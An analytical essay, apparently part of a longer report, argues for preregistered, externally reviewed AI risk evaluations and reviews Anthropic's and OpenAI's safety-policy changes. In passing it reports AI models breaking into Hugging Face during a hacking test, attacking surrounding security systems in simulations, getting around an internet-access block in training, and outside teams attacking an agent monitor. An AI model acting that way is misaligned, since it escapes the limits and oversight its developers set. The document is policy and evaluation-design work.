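A registered plan is useful only if the test still works when it is run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known security flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. These flaws were disclosed only between June and August 2026, so a plan registered a year earlier could not have listed them.

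OpenAI is also running out of danger levels. Its framework has two, High and Critical. It deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated the first Critical one in September.

Slower tests already take too long. Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so those tests no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Stage 1 review would add several months to the delay.

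A plan may also leave out a risk that nobody has thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra did not try to do so in any of the simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56% of them. The test is useful, but OpenAI thought of it because of the break-in.

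However, OpenAI had partly foreseen this risk, pointing out in its 2025 framework that a model good at both hacking and working alone might get past the barriers and monitors around it. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

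Developers can avoid much of this problem by deciding the question and the rule for choosing tests in advance, while leaving the test items open. OpenAI wrote its current definition of Critical by April 2025 and could still use it in September 2026. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

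A company could register a rule for replacing tests that have become too easy. For example, if a model scores above 90%, the company would write a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, and treat the model as dangerous until it had the results. Psychologists already register similar conditional rules for badly skewed data.

But a definition that lasts is usually vague, which leaves the company room to interpret the result as it likes. Two experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many", and Anthropic found its own pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". A good plan probably needs both a general definition and a precise test, so that when the test goes out of date, the company can use the definition to decide what the replacement has to measure.

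### Trials in machine-learning research

AI researchers have tried early review of study plans, but for ordinary papers, not safety decisions. Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, looked for reasons the field had ignored the format. He checked the 20 leading AI journals and found that 18 encouraged sharing code and data, but none offered registered reports.

He accepts that the format doesn't suit theoretical work or experiments meant to generate hypotheses, and that it slows down researchers who want to publish a new idea first. Most AI conferences also have one deadline and one round of review, which leaves no time to run a study between Stage 1 and Stage 2.

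He found the other excuses less convincing. For instance, his earlier survey had classed 81% of the papers at leading AI conferences as experimental, which counts against the excuse that AI research is mostly theoretical. Despite his paper's title, Gundersen concluded that he could not make a case against registered reports in AI, though he thought they suited journals better than conferences.

The organisers of two workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, tried to fit the format into a conference anyway. Authors submitted a proposal without results and ran the experiments only after reviewers had accepted it. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues complain in *The pre-registration workshop* that researchers chase the best score on standard benchmarks and leave out their failures, so other groups waste time repeating them.

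*Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the website of the 2021 workshop, lists a deadline of 19 September for proposals of up to five pages and a decision date of 22 October. The first review therefore took less than five weeks, compared with the Center for Open Science's average of about nine weeks for registered reports. Authors then had until the following spring to finish, and a second review was meant to check that they had made an honest attempt at the planned experiments.

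The 2020 workshop led to 23 full papers, according to PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020). In 2021 the organisers accepted ten proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021) lists only three finished papers. Some of the other seven teams may have published elsewhere, and some may have lost interest when their results were poor or the field had moved on.

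There seems to be no written count of how many of the ideas worked to compare with psychology's 44%, although NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021) describes a talk in which the organisers summarised the positive and negative results of earlier papers. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams call the workshops small initiatives with few submissions, and noted in 2025 that AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration.

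A lighter procedure may suit AI better. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) introduces a short template for researchers who train predictive models, and *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the project, explains its two phases. Researchers first record the problem, the data and the measure of success before looking for patterns. They then train and adjust the model and record the final method before opening the test data. Six doctoral students tried the template on the problem of predicting depression in teenagers.

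This resembles how the AI Security Institute tunes its prompts on separate tasks before the actual test. A developer could do the same with a dangerous-capability evaluation. It would have weeks to learn how to get the best performance from a new model, and would fix the method only before the final run.

### Nobody can promise a release

In-principle acceptance removes a psychologist's motive to find a positive result. The equivalent for an AI company would be a promise that it may release the model whatever the tests find, which would make the tests pointless. The company will therefore always lose something if the tests find danger, and a registered plan has to prevent bias while the company still has a motive to find the model safe.

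This seems to be the most serious of the four objections because preregistration without a promise to publish seems to have done little to lower psychology's rate of positive results.

The reply is that a journal gives an author both a public record of the result and a reward for producing it. An AI company can promise the record without the reward. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside groups would assess its models from inside the company, under protocols that include publication and dispute resolution. If outsiders can publish what they find, the company can't hide a bad result, but it may still prefer a test that is unlikely to produce one.

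A company can also make a bad result less damaging to itself by restricting a model instead of withholding it. OpenAI, for example, released Astra with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. If a company states beforehand which restrictions would follow from which result, its staff know that an alarming score will delay or limit the product but won't necessarily prevent its release. They then have less reason to avoid finding such a score. If the restrictions don't work, though, the company is still releasing a dangerous model, only more slowly.

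### Some plans and results have to stay secret

Readers can check a registered report against its plan because both are eventually public. But publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen might teach people how to make one. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws. If OpenAI had published the full record before anyone could fix the flaws, it would have revealed them to criminals. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

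But a plan can be fixed in advance without being public. Authors can keep an accepted Stage 1 plan under embargo even though reviewers have read it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of their reports, give those details to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

Companies can use secrecy to hide embarrassing information as well as dangerous information. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property and public safety. Readers can't tell which reason applies to a missing paragraph, so someone outside the company has to see the full text. Anthropic's policy provides for this only in certain circumstances, and none of its models required it when the company introduced the rule in February 2026.

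### What Anthropic did with its commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was built on conditional commitments, which are decision criteria in the sense used here. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

Some of this worked. Anthropic says the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had decided the model was below the threshold at which its policy required one.

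Other rules were not kept when they became inconvenient. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late because its staff were still improving how they elicited the model's capabilities. In response, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It also admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. These failures are small, and outsiders might never have heard of them without a written rule, but Anthropic concluded, among other things, that its policy needed more flexibility.

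On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to its ASL-3 security standard, which defines the kinds of thieves the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. A footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

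The change may have been minor, and Anthropic may have met the old standard too. But an employee with wide access is one of the more obvious people to steal a model, and Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard. In a registered report, an editor would decide whether such a change was minor, but Anthropic decided this itself, and it wanted to release the model. It did disclose the change, which most of the psychologists checked by Claesen and colleagues had not done when they departed from their plans.

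The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause training. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety. Finally, a company acting alone probably could not meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

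The company now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has replaced the hard commitments with what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and says it will grade its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In April 2026, it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though any company can do that.

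The first reason is a fair criticism of the tests, although Anthropic had already found a workable answer by adding safeguards when in doubt. The third is less convincing as a reason for dropping the pledge, because a promise to pause if adequate safeguards are not ready matters most when they are impossible. The company could now see how much it might lose by keeping the promise, especially if its competitors carried on.

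Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. The company says it rejected this option because it went against the spirit of the policy. In his critical review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open retreat to a quiet change just before a release. That seems right, because outsiders at least know that they should no longer rely on the pledge.

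### What OpenAI did when a model reached the top level

OpenAI's rules have changed as well. Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards meet this standard, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a committee of the board. Fortune (2025) reported that the company also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

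Under the 2025 rule for a model at the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said what those would be.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused any work on the model that didn't meet its new controls. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*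 (2026) also reported. It began releasing the model on 3 September.

OpenAI responded to an unwelcome result with expensive measures, when a company that only wanted a reassuring answer could have spent less. It says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

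It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule. Read literally, the rule required all development of a Critical model to stop until the company had specified the safeguards, but some work on Astra continued under tighter controls. OpenAI could reply that in August it had not yet established that Astra was Critical, or that the tighter controls were those safeguards, and the wording of the rule doesn't settle the question.

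Outsiders also cannot check whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI gave no minimum refusal rate for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind it, but the company could have called 85% sufficient too. It had fixed the danger level in advance but not the standard for the safeguards, so the most important part of the decision was still open when the results came in.

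The company also began to change the framework when it seemed that a model might reach the top level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document on 18 August, two weeks before it designated Astra as Critical. The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI good reasons to revise it. But a psychologist who rewrote her protocol when the first data arrived would have to go back to Stage 1, and OpenAI has no outside editor who can require that.

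ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that a model in training got around a block on internet access on 20 September. OpenAI then stopped work again, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

In August, OpenAI had described a narrower rule, under which staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. The company does not seem to have said in advance what would justify stopping work on all its most capable models, or what would allow that work to resume.

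AI companies may also have a file drawer of unpublished results. OpenAI publishes detailed safety results in a document that accompanies a model's launch, so results for a model it decides not to release may go unpublished. If companies generally work this way, the public record will consist mostly of models that passed, and the most alarming results will be the most likely to be missing.

According to ITHome, OpenAI has since begun requiring a "safety case", with stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

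On 30 November, OpenAI went further and called for rules that would apply to all leading developers. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones. This would address Anthropic's complaint about acting alone.

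Developers would first have to prove that they can monitor their models well enough. OpenAI says Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it released Astra with extra monitoring. Whether Astra would have passed the proposed test depends on what counts as "well enough", which OpenAI would need to define before it tests the next model.

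## What a registered AI risk evaluation would have to contain

A registered evaluation would have to settle in advance the points that Anthropic and OpenAI left open, especially how good a model's safeguards must be before release. The design proposed below does this for one biological risk. No company or government uses it. It draws on the evidence about registered reports, the proposals for AI evaluations described earlier, and a large laboratory trial of a similar risk.

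Suppose a developer about to release a new model wants to know whether the model could help novices make a dangerous virus and, if so, whether its safeguards would stop them. The developer plans two tests. In the novice trial, volunteers attempt laboratory work on a harmless virus, half with the model and half with only the internet. In the safeguard test, skilled outsiders try to get forbidden help from the version the public would use.

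### The Stage 1 plan

| Part of the plan | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Threat | A small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree tries to make a known dangerous virus |
| Model version | One exact version, without safeguards in the novice trial and with them in the safeguard test |
| Minimum elicitation | A floor on training, tools and computing, which testers may exceed |
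| Scoring | Assessors who don't know which group a sample came from, and written rules for refusals, half-right answers and cheating |
| Thresholds | A rise of ten percentage points in the share of novices who finish, and a 5% success rate in getting past the safeguards |
| Actions | One for every combination of results, including inconclusive ones |

Vaccaro points out that a provider may update a model without changing its name, so the plan should identify the exact version and the dates of testing. If the developer trains the model further, the results no longer apply until the outside body agrees that the change was minor.

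The minimum for elicitation is meant to stop a developer from passing by not trying hard enough. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's biological-risk verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, gives a possible example. In one task, people had two to three hours to design RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (fragments of text it reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but asked it to give the model more computing power or show how the score changed with the amount of computing used. A Stage 1 reviewer could have asked for this before the test. The plan could specify two budgets and treat the result as inconclusive if the model does much better with the larger one.

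If another AI model marks the answers, the developer should also register that model's version and instructions, and have experts mark a sample of the answers to check the model's marking.

The outside body would review all this before testing starts and could reject the plan. It would ask whether the harmless virus is a fair substitute for a dangerous one, whether the elicitation is strong enough, and whether the thresholds make sense.

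### How many novices the trial needs

The largest public trial of this kind shows how hard it is to choose the sample size. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without human help. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Seventy-seven of the volunteers could use the internet and leading language models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence.

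Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4% and 18.8%, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect such a wide gap. But the work was much harder than they had expected. Suppose that models actually raise the completion rate from 5% to 15%. For an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140

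where 0.10 is the average of the two rates. With 76 or 77 per group, the power is about 54%. Hong and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which needs about 110 people per group and would have given their trial about 66% power, though the more cautious exact test they eventually used brings this down to roughly 55%.

Even a trial with low power can be informative. The people with models did slightly worse, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends only to about 7 points in the models' favour, so a rise of ten points looks unlikely. But the interval for the relative risk runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could still have more than doubled a novice's chances.

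There were also signs that the models helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = .059), and a larger share of the model users reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The developer should register progress through the steps as a second outcome, since completion rates reveal little about who came close when almost nobody finishes. It should also include a positive control, such as a small group given an expert's written instructions. If those people rarely finish either, the work is too hard for the trial to detect help from a model.

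The volunteers may not have got the most out of the models. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for analysis. A real group might include somebody skilled at using models, so the plan should require more training, perhaps several days of practice.

If the model makes no difference, a trial with 140 people per group would rule out a ten-point rise more than nine times out of ten. The ten-point threshold is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer might reasonably object that it is too high, since a rise from 5% to 15% triples the success rate. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 435 people per group.

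Laboratory trials are too slow to finish before every release, as Anthropic found. Two new models arrived during the Hong trial, and the team let the volunteers use them, which was realistic but means the result can't be attributed to any one model. In the design here, the developer can release a model before the trial is finished but must treat the missing result as inconclusive. A reassuring result also stops applying when a more capable model arrives.

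### How many attempts the safeguard test needs

If each attempt to get past the safeguards has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 59 independent attempts all fail is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the true success rate were 5%, the probability of no successes in 58 attempts would be 0.051, so 58 attempts are slightly too few to put the 95% upper bound below 5%. After 59 attempts with no successes, the developer can put the bound just below 5%. If one attempt succeeds, the same bound requires 93 attempts in total.

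The developer has to choose between testing 59 people and testing 93 beforehand. If it stops at 59 when nobody has succeeded, but continues to 93 when one person has, safeguards that 5% of people can get past will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

The attempts must also be independent, which is harder to arrange. Suppose the testers make 60 attempts using six tricks, with ten rewordings of each. Safeguards that recognize a trick will probably stop all ten versions. If the ten always succeed or fail together, the developer really has six observations, and the upper bound is

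1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per trick and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated attempts to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 60 attempts count as about 11 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 24%. A model's attempts at similar laboratory tasks are also correlated, because a gap in its knowledge will make it fail all of them. The plan should therefore require at least 59 different tricks, from several testers who work separately.

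A 5% success rate may still be too high. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 independent attempts. To show that the risk over 20 attempts is below 5%, the developer would need about 1,170 independent test attempts with no successes. The plan must state how many attempts a real attacker would get before the developer closes the account, and set the number of test attempts accordingly. The 59 attempts in this example are enough only if the developer closes accounts almost immediately.

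The testers should come from outside the company. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### What each result would lead to

| Novice trial | Safeguard test | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out a ten-point rise | Any result | Release with ordinary safeguards |
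| Cannot rule out a ten-point rise, failed its quality checks, or is unfinished | No success in 59 independent attempts | Release with the strong safeguards that passed |
| Cannot rule out a ten-point rise, failed its quality checks, or is unfinished | At least one success, or fewer than 59 independent attempts | No public release until repaired safeguards pass a new test |

An inconclusive trial leads to the same action as a worrying one, so a developer gains nothing by running a small trial.

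The developer could abuse the last row by making trivial repairs and retesting until it passed by chance. If the true success rate stays at 5%, five rounds of 59 attempts give it a 22% chance of passing at least once. The developer should therefore publish every round, and the plan should require more attempts in each new round.

A cheap screening test could sometimes make the trial unnecessary. McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which human novices score 60%. The developer registers that a model score below 60% is strong evidence against a dangerous ability, while a higher score is only weak evidence for one and means more testing is needed. This is sensible, but Anthropic's models already pass most of the company's quick biology tests, so the screen would mainly help developers of weaker models.

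### How the developer could change the plan

A developer will sometimes have good reasons to change its criteria. Hong and colleagues changed theirs several times. They preregistered the trial on AsPredicted before the volunteers started, and registered a detailed statistical plan during the study, before they knew which volunteers had used the models. On the second day, they added an easier standard for measuring liquids so that more people could move on to the main tasks. After the study, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because they could give volunteers only small amounts of the DNA needed to make the virus. They also replaced the registered statistical test because so few people had finished.

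These changes look reasonable, and the paper discloses them. Nobody analysing the data knew who was in which group, so the team could not easily have picked a threshold that favoured one side. A developer running the safeguard test has no such protection, because it can see whether the result is good or bad for it as soon as an attempt succeeds.

In this design, every amendment would have a date and a written reason. The outside body would have to approve it before anybody saw the results it affected, and the final report would give the verdict under both the original and the amended criteria. A developer that has seen the results could still change the criteria for its next model. It could also add safeguards at any time without approval, because the process should not delay precautions.

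Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons illustrates why readers need both verdicts. Anthropic revised it on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In June, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

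A model that gives attackers significant uplift sounds much like one that can significantly help them, so the old wording might well have led to the opposite verdict. The new wording may still be better, since "significantly help" is vague and could describe a good textbook. But a reader who sees only the new verdict could easily think the models had stayed below a fixed threshold. The amendment rule would have required Anthropic to report a verdict under the old wording too.

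Anthropic has already done something similar for another part of its risk assessment. It found that its biological filters had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report therefore raised February's risk rating from very low to low, and gave both ratings.

### What Stage 2 would check and publish

At Stage 2, the outside body compares the records of both tests with the plan. It checks the model version, the amount of elicitation, the number of distinct tricks and the dates of any amendments. It then publishes the result by a fixed deadline, even if the developer decides not to release the model. The title and date of the plan should be public from the start, so outsiders can notice if a report never appears.

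Ideally, the outside body would also record the test settings. In cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, Reuel and colleagues found that the developers had reported none of the basic settings needed to reproduce a test, and the outsiders had reported 16.6% of them. Both rates are low, but a Stage 2 reviewer could refuse to approve an incomplete record.

The plan should list the kinds of detail that will stay secret, such as the tricks that worked and any laboratory advice that would also apply to a dangerous virus. The outside body should see these details and confirm that they support the verdict. The developer should never be able to withhold the verdict or the number of attempts and successes.

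A recent agreement between Anthropic and METR contains much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

### Who could play the journal's part

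A journal editor can reject a weak plan and withhold publication. An outside body would likewise need the power to reject an AI developer's evaluation plan and to withhold something the developer wants. It would also need access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited time, information and access to the model, and that the EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

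| Candidate | Independence from the developer | Right to publish | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | High: public money | Depends on its agreement with the developer | None of its own |
| METR at Anthropic | Fairly high, but Anthropic chose it | Yes, with limited redactions | None, apart from publicity |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Fairly high, but Anthropic chose it | Only with Anthropic's approval | None |
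| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Low: Anthropic pays it, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced the arrangement | None |
| Auditors under Illinois SB 315 | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Depends on the legal terms | Possible, if the law makes release depend on the audit |

The AI Security Institute seems the best candidate to do the Stage 1 review, because it already reviews its own test plans before testing starts and, as a government body, is well placed to keep biological secrets. But it is not a regulator, so a developer could ignore its objections.

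Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, have much better access. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let them in. Anthropic's chief executive said that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. But on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

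Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top one. SecureBio, the biosecurity group reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. So the specialist reviewer for the risk in this design has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

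Faculty has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic funds its work directly, and Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Apollo Research, one of the four groups OpenAI has agreed to let in, will test four claims it has named in advance, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. This is close to registering hypotheses, although none of the claims concerns biology. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but points out that the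 arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Evaluators chosen by a company can still disagree with it in public. Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. But METR's reviews of the August report came out in October and November, two to three months after Anthropic published it, which was too late to change decisions already made, though the reviews could still improve the next assessment.

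Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them.

Auditors under Illinois SB 315, state legislation on advanced AI, would at least have a legal basis. But auditors usually check whether a company has followed its own rules, which covers only Stage 2. To fully replace the editor, they would also need the power to reject a weak plan before testing. They may be reluctant to reject plans if developers choose and pay them.

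A combination therefore looks more promising than any single candidate. A government institute could approve the plan, embedded evaluators could check it from the inside, and a law could require both approvals before release. In the meantime, companies could at least stop choosing their own examiners. Anthropic took a step toward this in April 2026 when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust had not yet requested a review when the August report came out.

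### How to measure whether registration helps

The rate of alarming results can't show whether tests have improved. A better measure would be how often evaluators miss a real danger, which requires testing models whose abilities someone already knows.

Researchers could create such models by training some to have a harmless but difficult laboratory skill that appears only with good elicitation. They would then ask evaluation teams to find out which models have the skill, and randomly assign half the teams to register a plan and have it reviewed. To imitate a developer's incentives, they could pay every team a bonus for each model it cleared. If registered teams found the skill 90% of the time and the others 60%, about 32 evaluations of skilled models in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also include models without the skill, to check that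 registered teams weren't just calling every model dangerous.

Such an experiment would use small models and artificial incentives, so following real evaluations would also be worthwhile. A year later, a second team with more time could retest the same model versions and count how many of the original verdicts had been too reassuring. If only volunteers registered their plans, the comparison with unregistered evaluations would have the same weakness as the one in psychology, because the most careful developers would probably volunteer first.
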